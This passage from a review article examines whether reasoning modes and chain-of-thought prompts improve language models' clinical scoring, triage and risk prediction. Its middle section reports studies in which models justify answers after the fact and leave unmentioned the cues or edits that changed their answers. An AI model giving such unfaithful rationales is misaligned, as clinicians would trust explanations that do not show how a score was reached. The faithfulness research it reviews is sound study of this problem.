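In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a chain-of-thought instruction on both reasoning and ordinary models. The models had to read Chinese hospital records, identify any of 22 complications, such as pneumonia or a leak where the bowel was rejoined, and grade their severity. The basic prompt asked for the findings in JSON. The chain-of-thought version added a "think" field, where the model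 gave its rationale before its conclusions.

With the instruction, the ordinary models improved significantly in F1, precision and sensitivity, several of them with p < 0.001. The reasoning models' gains were marginal and not significant. They had already done better with the basic prompt, where only reasoning models beat the human experts. They still had room to improve, though, as the open reasoning model QwQ 32B reached an F1 of 0.602, against 0.575 for the experts.

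Splitting the task had a similar effect. Gao and colleagues kept the "think" field but asked about one complication per call instead of all 22 at once. This greatly improved the performance of the ordinary Qwen 3 models but did not significantly change that of DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ 32B.

| Ordinary Qwen 3 model | F1 gain from splitting, first hospital (46 patients) | F1 gain from splitting, second hospital (102 patients) |
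|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.273 | 0.256 |
| 8 billion | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| 14 billion | 0.188 | 0.267 |
| 32 billion | 0.153 | 0.207 |

Built-in reasoning and splitting may help in partly the same way, since both let a model deal with one complication at a time. The two versions of Qwen 3 Next behaved similarly on the MADRS, where reasoning helped with the direct total but not with single symptoms. A hospital that can run only a small model without built-in reasoning could use splitting instead, but the model would have to read the same record 22 times.

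### Emergency-room decisions

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on and off, using nearly 4,000 visits to one US emergency department. The models assigned a triage score on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, gave the diagnosis code, and predicted where the patient went next, such as home or a hospital bed.

Each model was also tested with two prompts. The plain prompt asked for the answer alone. The "step-back" prompt first asked for general principles, such as what distinguishes the triage levels, and then sent those principles back with the patient's details. Because the model did not reason visibly about the individual patient, the step-back prompt is closer to having the model write its own rubric than to chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, each uncertain by about 1.5 percentage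 points.

| Task | Model | Plain, thinking off | Plain, thinking on | Step-back, thinking off | Step-back, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage level | GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Triage level | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.1 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| Diagnosis code | GPT-5.2 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| Diagnosis code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 34.6 | 35.1 |
| Next destination | GPT-5.2 | 64.8 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
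| Next destination | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 64.9 |

Thinking had a large effect only on GPT-5.2's prediction of the next destination, which improved by 7 to 8 points. Claude got slightly worse on the same task. On triage level, the closest of the three tasks to a clinical score, thinking helped or hurt slightly depending on the prompt. All the triage results are modest, because always answering "3" would be correct for about 55% of the patients.

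The step-back prompt helped GPT-5.2 with diagnosis whether thinking was on or off. It lowered accuracy on destination for both models in both modes. Its effect depended more on the task than on the thinking mode.

Thinking seems to have made GPT-5.2 less likely to choose admission. In an analysis that also took the diagnosis into account, its accuracy on patients who went home rose from 37% to 52%, but on admitted patients it fell from 87% to 80%. A hospital worried about sending sick people home might prefer the version without thinking, despite its lower overall accuracy.

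Mehandru and colleagues also tested how well the models revise a diagnosis as evidence arrives. At each step, the model rated how much a new finding changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 to +2, and then re-ranked the candidate diagnoses. GPT-5.2's ratings agreed with physicians' about equally well with thinking (weighted kappa 0.676) and without it (0.677). Claude's rankings were significantly worse with thinking (rank correlation 0.591) than without it (0.636).

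With thinking, Claude also gave non-zero ratings to more findings (737 of 787, up from 418), and its ratings matched its own rankings less often. Reasoning therefore made Claude more prone to overreact to single findings, a tendency McCoy and colleagues had seen in earlier models. It did not have this effect on GPT-5.2.

Supplying a physician's one-sentence rationale for each finding helped far more than thinking, raising GPT-5.2's kappa from 0.677 to 0.795. Some of that gain may come from the rationale pointing to the right diagnosis.

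### ASA class in heart surgery

*Evaluation of the reliability of large language models for ASA-PS classification* (Iwabu, Juri and colleagues, 2026) compared fast and thinking modes on the ASA class itself. In January 2026, two models, each in both modes, received summaries of 32 heart and vascular surgery patients in Osaka, without a rubric. Five specialists had agreed on a reference class for each patient.

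| Rater | Agreement with the specialists' class | Patients (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 75.0% | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 68.8% | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Fast | 62.5% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 High Thinking | 59.4% | 19 |
| Two trainee anaesthetists, average | 42.2% | 13.5 |

Both thinking modes did worse, but one by only two patients and the other by only one. Iwabu and colleagues ran each case once, so another run could reverse the order. They also presented all 32 cases in a single conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

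GPT-5.2's two modes differed much more in the classes they chose than in their accuracy. Instant put 63% of patients in class 4 and Thinking only 19%, so the two modes gave different classes to at least 14 of the 32 patients. The two specialists who rated the cases individually put 38% in class 4. Instant probably rated too many patients as severe and Thinking too few, which could leave their accuracy about equal. A hospital that switched modes would see a large change in its recorded classes, even though the two modes' agreement figures are similar.

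These results do not match the 2024 finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-4 Turbo assigned ASA classes more accurately when it reasoned first. However, the best prompts in that study also contained 20 or 50 solved examples.

### Questions that take several steps

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, ran both comparisons on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinicians at Stanford had written the 301 questions, along with reference answers based on the patients' records. Before the test, Basu sorted the questions by how many steps they require. Finding the patient's allergy list takes one step, while summarising all specialist consultations takes four. Calculating a CHA2DS2-VASc score would probably be a four-step question, since it draws on several entries in the record.

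The first condition used a direct prompt for a concise answer. The second used the same prompt with thinking on. The third had thinking off and used a prompt with instructions to identify what the model needed, quote the relevant entries, link them to a conclusion and then answer.

| Steps required | Questions | Direct | Thinking on | Written four-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 30.6% | 34.2% | 28.8% |
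| 2 | 46 | 28.3% | 30.4% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 42 | 21.4% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 102 | 17.6% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| All | 301 | 24.6% | 26.6% | 19.3% |

Built-in thinking raised accuracy by 2 points, which was not significant, and the written instruction lowered it by 5. Neither kind of reasoning made accuracy fall less steeply as the number of steps in a question increased, although reasoning should help most on questions with many steps.

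The instruction also changed the type of error. Invented facts fell from 9.6% of answers to 0.3%, while missing or empty answers rose from 58.8% to 76.1%. Having to quote an entry probably stops the model from making one up. In clinical scoring, this means fewer wrong scores but more patients without a score.

The test is limited evidence about thinking, mainly because the model hardly used its thinking mode. It averaged 70 to 136 thinking tokens per question (about 50 to 100 words), depending on the number of steps, out of an allowance of 3,000. The marker was also stricter than some physicians would be, and the model saw only the first 8,000 characters of the organised record, though a longer excerpt of 32,000 characters did not raise accuracy.

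The reasoning model o4-mini, set to high effort, reasoned about ten times as long and answered 28.6% of questions correctly. Its accuracy also fell with the number of steps. Within each group of questions, Claude thought for less time before correct answers than before wrong ones, which suggests that it thinks longer when a question is hard but still often fails. Kebe and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their depression interviews.

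### Newer models, different results

Tests of models from later in 2026 also gave conflicting results. In September, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* reported on seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that received a case in stages and could either wait for more evidence or submit a diagnosis. With thinking on, they submitted too early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases, and calibration error rose for all seven. Accuracy fell for every model except Qwen3-8B, which rose from 10.9% to 11.3% and had already submitted too early in 99.1% of cases without thinking.

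The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) reports a result much more favorable to thinking. The KMed-31B developers trained separate thinking and non-thinking medical models from the open model Gemma-4-31B. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, the original model scored only 0.85 points higher with thinking than without it. After medical training, the thinking model scored 9.61 points higher than the non-thinking one. The same training changed the thinking model's scores on four sets of multiple-choice questions by at most 0.26 points.

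The value of a thinking mode can depend on what its developers trained it to do. KMed-31B's developers trained for behaviour such as asking for missing information, which matters in a conversation but much less when a model gives a score from a fixed record.

### Tokens, delay and missing scores

Giving a model more tokens to reason with is a form of test-time scaling, which *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) describes as a way to raise accuracy without further training. The extra tokens take time and computation every time the model runs. If a hospital scores 500 patients one after another with a model that writes 50 tokens per second, a single digit takes a fraction of a second per patient. Writing 1,500 tokens of reasoning takes 30 seconds per patient, or just over four hours for the whole list. Running requests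 in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

A chain-of-thought instruction can increase token use even for a reasoning model. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 560 tokens per multiple-choice question with a plain prompt and 1,044 with a chain-of-thought prompt, counting both input and output.

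Turning on thinking can make a model much slower with little change in accuracy. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions, a task outside medicine. Thinking made responses three times slower for Ministral 3, five times slower for Gemma 4 and 21 times slower for Qwen 3, and it changed accuracy by no more than 2 points.

Long reasoning sometimes improves accuracy. *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models With Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained small models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to detect heart disease from children's heart scan reports. Qwen-2.5-7B reached its best accuracy, 92.4%, at an average of about 10,000 tokens per case. When the training chains were repetitive, accuracy stopped rising at about 2,000 tokens, and smaller models got worse as the reasoning got longer.

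A long chain can also leave no room for the score. Software usually limits the length of a reply, and the limit often includes the hidden reasoning. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and the model uses all of them to reason about the hernia patient, the software receives no ASA class. Mehandru and colleagues therefore allowed most reasoning models at least 2,000 tokens for a one-word answer, compared with 100 for ordinary models. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only 100, although they list it as a reasoning model, so its results may reflect little or no reasoning.

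Time limits cause the same problem. When Basu raised Claude's thinking allowance to 16,000 tokens, 122 of the 301 questions ran past a 30-minute limit and produced no answer. Long reasoning probably didn't cause the delays, because 16,000 tokens normally take only minutes to write and the completed answers averaged fewer than 200 thinking tokens. The online service may have caused them, but a clinic would still be missing those scores.

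Running a small reasoning model on a hospital's own computers avoids dependence on an online service but can lead to formatting errors. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (2026), the full DeepSeek-R1 answered medical questions more accurately than o3-mini at high effort but took much longer. The local 8-billion-parameter version often broke the required answer format, so more of its replies needed checking by hand.

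## Does the written reasoning show how the score was reached?

Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. When researchers altered the facts in medical exam questions, most models kept their original answers and gave reasoning that never mentioned the change. A clinician can still check the facts and sums in the reasoning, but studies disagree on whether reading it helps clinicians catch mistakes.

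### A rationale that a clinician can check

Reasoning before the score may still be worth asking for even if it does not improve accuracy. A bare "3" for the hernia patient gives the anaesthetist nothing to check, but if the model also writes "HbA1c 10.1%, so the diabetes is poorly controlled", the anaesthetist can compare that with the record in a few seconds.

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) made an early form of this argument for GPT-4 in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They took diagnosis questions from the US medical licensing exam, removed the answer options, and compared an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with four prompts that imitated ways doctors reason, such as listing the possible diagnoses first or updating a probability with each finding. GPT-4 got 76% right with the ordinary prompt and between 72% and 78% with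 the others, and none of the differences was significant. The case for the new prompts was therefore that they gave doctors a familiar kind of argument to inspect.

Savage and colleagues evaluated 100 of GPT-4's rationales to see whether inspecting them would help. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales that led to wrong answers and 18% of those that led to right ones. Suppose those rates hold for 100 answers, of which 24 are wrong, and a clinician spots all the false logic. The clinician would find it behind about 16 of the wrong answers and 14 of the right ones. Of the remaining 70 answers, about 8 would be wrong, or 12%. An answer whose rationale had no false logic would therefore be half as likely to be wrong as the average answer, which is useful but not enough to rely on.

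Savage and colleagues also raised the possibility that GPT-4 chose a diagnosis first and then wrote an explanation in the style they had asked for. If so, the rationale would be a readable argument for the answer but would not show how GPT-4 reached it.

### Faithful, plausible and medically correct reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, plausible if it convinces the reader, and medically correct if what it states is true. Suppose a model puts every surgical patient with diabetes in ASA class 3, but writes that the hernia patient is in class 3 because of her HbA1c. The rationale is plausible and medically correct, and the class is right, but the rationale is not faithful because the HbA1c did not affect the class. The model would also put a patient with an HbA1c of 6.5% in class 3, perhaps with an equally fluent rationale. Another model might put the hernia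 patient in class 2 because she climbs stairs easily and give that as its reason, in which case its reasoning would be faithful but its score would be wrong.

Faithfulness matters less when the reader can verify the score. If a clinician confirms each point of a CHA2DS2-VASc score and the points add up, the score is right however the model produced it. For a MADRS grade, the clinician can confirm what the patient said but not how much weight it deserves, and the raters of the PTSD explanations had the same difficulty. For a predicted risk of death, every sentence in the rationale can be true and the probability still far off, so the reader depends much more on knowing what determined the estimate.

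### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering something and checking whether the answer changes. The table applies the standard tests to the hernia patient, assuming the model first gave her class 3 because of her HbA1c.

| Test | What the researcher does | What faithful reasoning should lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the reasoning | Deletes the sentence about HbA1c, or changes 10.1% to 6.5% in it, and lets the model continue | A different class, probably 2 |
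| Edit the evidence | Changes the HbA1c in the record to 6.5% and runs the prompt again | New reasoning that mentions good control, and class 2 |
| Add a biasing cue | Adds "The surgeon thinks this is class 2" to the prompt | If the class moves to 2, reasoning that mentions the surgeon's opinion |

These tests come from general research on language models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how, in 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened and paraphrased Claude models' chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them. The same year, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations did not mention.

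Later work found the problem without planted cues. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) saw models justify answers after the fact in response to realistic prompts, at rates that varied widely between models. However, *Lie to Me* cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

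Each test can also mislead. A model can work out the class again from the record after a sentence of its reasoning is removed. Editing the evidence shows little if the right answer stays the same, and adding a cue shows only how that cue influences the model. Asking a model which facts mattered most, as Kuo and colleagues did in the brain haemorrhage study, does not test faithfulness unless someone checks the list against the model's behaviour.

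### An audit of 14 models on medical questions

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited both the reasoning and the evidence. They tested nine open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of them medical, and two 8-billion-parameter models trained to reason. They also ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 200 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. They made 17 kinds of edit to the reasoning and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 replies.

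Three groups of edits changed the clinical evidence in the question by swapping the patient's age or sex, negating a finding (so that "reports fever" became "does not report fever"), or reversing a word such as "mild" or "acute". For the 11 open models, Xu and colleagues checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. The table shows the share of cases in each combination, with two figures calculated by subtraction.

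| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |

In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

An unchanged answer was usually reasonable, though. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed for 98.5% of them that neither the edit nor its wording clearly made the original answer wrong. The evidence against the models is therefore that their reasoning did not mention the edit. In some cases that omission is also reasonable, since a doctor treating a broken wrist would not discuss the absence of a fever. Xu and colleagues accept that a model might take in a change without mentioning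 it, so the 72.9% may overstate how often the reasoning ignores the evidence.

The cases in which the answer did change, about a fifth of the total, are more worrying. In roughly 85% of them, the reasoning did not mention the edit, so a clinician comparing the two replies could not have seen why the answer changed. One model, Meditron-7B, accounts for a good part of these unexplained changes, since its answer changed without explanation in more than half of its cases. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, a change to the patient's age or sex led a model to treat a possible case of sepsis as non-urgent.

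Editing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy. The median change across the 14 models was about zero, and GPT-4o scored 85% with both its original reasoning and the damaged versions. The two reasoning models kept their original answer after at least one of the cuts to their reasoning in 93% of cases. The models could have solved the question again, since it was still in the prompt, or they might never have needed the reasoning. The second explanation fits the finding that the nine other open models did about as well when they answered directly, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points in favor of the direct prompt.

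Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did determine the answer, and they do not claim to have shown that.

The results may not carry over to clinical scores. Most of the models were small, and a model can often recognise the answer to an exam question at once. In Jang and colleagues' intensive care experiment, by contrast, the reasoning probably determined the score. A rule-based score would be a clearer test because the correct effect of each edit is known. Changing the 76-year-old woman's age to 70 should lower her CHA2DS2-VASc score from 5 to 4, and the reasoning should give her one point for age instead of two.

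### Deleting the findings that a model cites

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 licensing exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

Correct answers depended on the cited concepts less often than wrong answers did (21.2% against 39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But several findings often support a correct diagnosis. A doctor who sees a raised troponin level and a heart tracing typical of a heart attack will still diagnose one without hearing about the patient's chest pain.

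Chance may also explain part of the difference. When the researchers repeated the original questions ten times, OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer only 73% of the time. It scored 28% on the deletion test, but a model that unstable would often change its answer even if nothing had been deleted. Models probably change their answers more often on questions they get wrong, which would make those answers look more dependent on the cited evidence. The method therefore needs a control that repeats the unedited question.

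In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as a reason for its answer about a newborn with a heart defect. The researchers counted the syndrome as a genuine cause of the answer because the answer changed after they removed it. But the printed case never mentions the syndrome, so it is unclear what they removed.

### Justifying an answer already chosen

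*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, August 2025) compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts on clinical inference. Models read a short premise, such as a trial result or a patient description, and decided whether a statement followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The test had ten items for each of four kinds of reasoning, and each of six models answered every item ten times with each prompt.

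| Model | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.233 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.105 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.175 | 0.233 |
| Mean | 0.196 | 0.226 |

The mean gain of 0.03 is about one item in 40, and the first three models reason by default. Jullien and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the gain.

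All the accuracies are below the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three labels. The models had the relevant medical knowledge, since they correctly classified separate true-or-false statements about it 91.8% of the time. The marking may explain part of the low accuracy. When a statement claims that a drug works based on a trial with no comparison group, the template gives "contradiction" as the right label, but the discussion treats "neutral" as correct. A model that answered "neutral", the more sensible label, may have been marked wrong.

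Jullien and colleagues read the chains of thought and found that many seemed to explain an answer the model had already chosen. These chains repeated a percentage or a doctor's opinion from the premise without applying any clinical principle. In one item, 20 of 70 trial patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had a heart attack. One model accepted the statement that injection-site pain posed the highest risk because it had the highest percentage. Yet when asked directly, nearly all the models agreed that a heart attack is the greater risk.

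This is an impression from reading the text, not a test of what caused the answers. The injection-site reply could be a justification written afterwards, but it may equally be a faithful record of reasoning that confused frequency with risk. In that case, a clinician who read it would spot the mistake immediately.

### What clinicians do with the reasoning

According to research reviewed in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations tend to change how much weight clinicians give AI advice but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. The most direct test of written reasoning gave a more favorable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from images and a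 short description, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no support (percentage points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
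| A chain of thought and a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Radiologists who read a chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find and correct the model's errors. But the last column shows that both groups followed wrong advice about equally often, which gives little support for that conclusion. Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it wrote a chain of thought. Among the cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every format, chain of thought had no significant effect, but this restriction also removed many of the cases where support could make a difference.

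In a study of skin disease, primary care providers did best when they saw only the model's prediction, with no explanation, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The clinicians resisted wrong advice better, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that they deferred more when they saw the advice before forming their own opinion, especially with explanations from a language model.

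Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice. Both groups saw written advice, so the trial does not show whether an answer alone would have misled them less. In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased model output greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from AI help, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

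These studies are about diagnoses, but a suggested score can mislead clinicians in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment did not test written reasoning, but it shows that a suggested score can strongly influence radiologists even without an argument for it.

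Asking clinicians to commit to their own answer first may weaken that pull, but it does not remove it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, mostly dermatologists, answered each question before seeing the model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so an answer that already seemed convincing may have made its sources look better. Sources are also not the same as written reasoning, although a rationale that quotes the patient's record could persuade a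 clinician in much the same way.

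## How can a prompt or a trained model keep the reasoning and a usable score?

So far, language models can write out their reasoning and still give a graded risk only after special training. These models get most of their accuracy from learning what happened to past patients. Reasoning slightly improved accuracy in two projects and slightly reduced it in a third. A prompt can ask for reasoning in the same format, but it can't provide that training.

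### A case for each outcome and no verdict

Jang and colleagues developed a training method called TRIAGE to counter risk polarization, the shift of risks towards 0 or 1. It teaches Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make the case for each outcome separately and then answer without drawing a conclusion first. For the man with severe pneumonia, the reply would have three parts:

1. A rationale for survival, with only the findings that favour it, such as a falling need for oxygen.
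2. A rationale for death in hospital, with only the findings that point to it, such as low blood pressure.
3. The heading "Final Decision" and a single token, 0 for survival or 1 for death.

The risk is the answer-token probability of "1", calculated from the model's raw scores, called logits, for "1" and "0":

$$\text{risk} = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0} + e^{\ell_1}}$$

If the logit of "1" is 2 below the logit of "0", the predicted risk is 0.12. A sentence such as "he will probably survive" just before the answer might widen the gap to 8, which would lower the predicted risk to 0.0003. The fixed layout prevents this by excluding such sentences.

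The model learns to write the rationales in either order. In use, it writes one reply in each order and averages the two risk estimates. A single reply was nearly as accurate (AUPRC of 0.561 or 0.562, against 0.564 for the average), so a hospital could generate just one and halve the computation.

### Three stages of training

Jang and colleagues used a stronger model to write the training texts. They told it to assume that a patient would die and list only the findings that support this, and then, in a separate request, to do the same assuming that the patient would survive. In both requests, they told it not to mention the other outcome or invent evidence, and let it leave the rationale blank when nothing supported the outcome. They then joined the two rationales and added the true outcome as the last token. Every patient has a rationale for each outcome, so the model being trained cannot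 infer the true outcome from which rationales are present.

In the next stage, supervised training, Qwen3-4B learns to reproduce these texts.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight replies per patient and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward encourages correct ranking of patients by their log-odds of death, ln(p / (1 − p)). It penalises a reply about a patient who died unless its log-odds are at least 1 above those of the survivors in the same batch. If a survivor has a risk of 0.12 (log-odds of −2), the reply about the patient who died must give a risk of at least 0.27 (log-odds of −1) to avoid the penalty.

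A separate loss on the answer token equals −ln of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. For a patient who died, a predicted risk of death of 0.12 gives a loss of 2.1, and a risk of 0.27 gives a loss of 1.3.

### Results on five sets of records

Jang and colleagues tested the method on five public sets of intensive care records, against ten specialised models that predict risk from irregular measurements but write no explanation. In the table, the "best specialised model" is the one with the highest AUPRC on that dataset. The last column is the Brier score from predicting the base rate as every patient's risk.

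| Dataset and outcome | Share with outcome | AUPRC, best specialised model | AUPRC, TRIAGE | Brier, TRIAGE after supervised training | Brier, TRIAGE after reinforcement learning | Brier, same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012, death | 14.2% | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.122 |
| PhysioNet 2019, sepsis within 6 hours | 4.0% | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.091 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
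| MIMIC-III, death | 13.2% | 0.505 | 0.541 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.115 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 13.4% | 0.613 | 0.616 | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| eICU, death | 17.6% | 0.582 | 0.587 | 0.156 | 0.102 | 0.145 |

TRIAGE ranked patients about as well as the best specialised models. It was clearly better only on MIMIC-III, and it did worse on sepsis. Most of the other differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

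The probabilities improved far more than the ranking. After supervised training alone, the Brier scores on all five datasets were worse than those from giving everyone the same risk. Reinforcement learning made them better on all five and cut the average calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038.

Reasoning may have had little to do with this improvement. In supervised training, half of the patients in each batch had died, which teaches a model to expect far too many deaths. In reinforcement learning, the batches had roughly the natural share of deaths, and the loss on the answer token penalised risks that were too high. These two changes could have corrected the probabilities even in a model that writes no reasoning. Jang and colleagues did not train such a model with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the reasoning helped.

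The reward based on other patients also helped only modestly. Replacing it with a simpler reward for the probability of the true outcome lowered AUPRC on PhysioNet 2012 from 0.644 to 0.625 and raised calibration error from 0.079 to 0.087.

TRIAGE may suit hospitals with few past cases. With 1% of the PhysioNet 2012 training data, or about 96 patients, AUPRC was 0.400 for TRIAGE and 0.353 for the best specialised model in the comparison, though results varied by about 0.05 between runs. With 5% of the data, the two were nearly level (0.490 and 0.480). TRIAGE takes about 0.17 seconds per patient on a powerful graphics processor, while the specialised models average under 0.004 seconds.

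### What clinicians thought of the rationales

Two clinicians rated rationales for 30 intensive care stays from 1 to 5. Rationales that gave reasons for both outcomes averaged 4.55 for helpfulness, compared with 3.93 for those that gave reasons for only one. Correctness ratings were almost the same (4.35 and 4.32). One clinician rated the two-sided rationales 0.93 points more helpful and the other 0.30 points, though the 0.30 difference could be chance.

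GPT-5.1, without any special training, got the highest helpfulness rating from clinicians, 4.73, but it ranked patients much less accurately than TRIAGE, with an AUPRC of 0.493 against 0.590. A rationale's helpfulness rating is therefore not a reliable guide to the accuracy of the risk estimate given with it. The clinicians only rated the texts, so the review doesn't show whether a second rationale helps anyone catch a wrong prediction.

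Jang and colleagues tested faithfulness by erasing the measurements that a rationale cited and running the model again. The predictions moved further from the originals as the researchers erased more cited measurements, but barely changed when they erased the same number of randomly chosen values. So the cited measurements matter to the prediction, but a model that did not use its rationale would behave the same way if the rationale happened to list the most important measurements.

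Invented evidence was rare. A model acting as judge found that 1.3% of 1,000 rationales cited a feature or value that was not in the record. One rationale for survival stated that the patient's Glasgow Coma Scale score had stayed at 8 or above, although the last reading was 3.

### The parts that a prompt can copy

Anyone can ask for the same layout. A prompt might read:

```
List the findings that support survival.
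Then list the findings that support death in hospital.
Do not say which outcome is more likely.
End with one digit: 1 for death, 0 for survival.
```

The user can then run the prompt again with the first two lines swapped and average the results. If the model's output probabilities are not available, the user can request a probability in the last line instead.

Jang and colleagues did not test this full layout on an untrained model. Their closest test, a one-sentence instruction to weigh both sides, improved calibration only slightly. Good ranking and calibration probably need training on outcomes, though local recalibration can correct the probabilities afterwards.

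### A model that reasons from coded records

*GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) is a better test of what reasoning adds, because it includes a version of the model trained to answer directly. The system connects Qwen3-1.7B to a separate network that condenses a patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results into a form the language model can read. The language model lists findings from the record, reasons about them and answers yes or no. The three outcomes it predicts in MIMIC-IV are death in hospital, a stay longer than seven days, and readmission within 30 days.

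Training began with about 2,500 rationales written by a larger model that had access to the true outcomes. After this stage the average AUROC was only 0.658, and 99.8% of the probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98. Shin and Kim then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and for citing findings that are in the record, plus a loss on the answer token. AUROC rose to 0.866, and the share of extreme probabilities fell to 31%. Some of the remaining extreme probabilities are probably justified, since only about 3% of the patients died.

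Shin and Kim estimated each patient's risk by sampling five chains of thought and reading the probability of "yes" after each one. Averaging the five probabilities raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.867 and AUPRC from 0.482 to 0.490. The gain was small, probably because the chains for one patient mostly led to similar risks, so a single chain may be enough for this model.

The table compares the reasoning version with the direct version and with LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model that used only counts of the codes in each record.

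| Outcome and measure | LightGBM | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, AUPRC | 0.452 | 0.430 | 0.364 |
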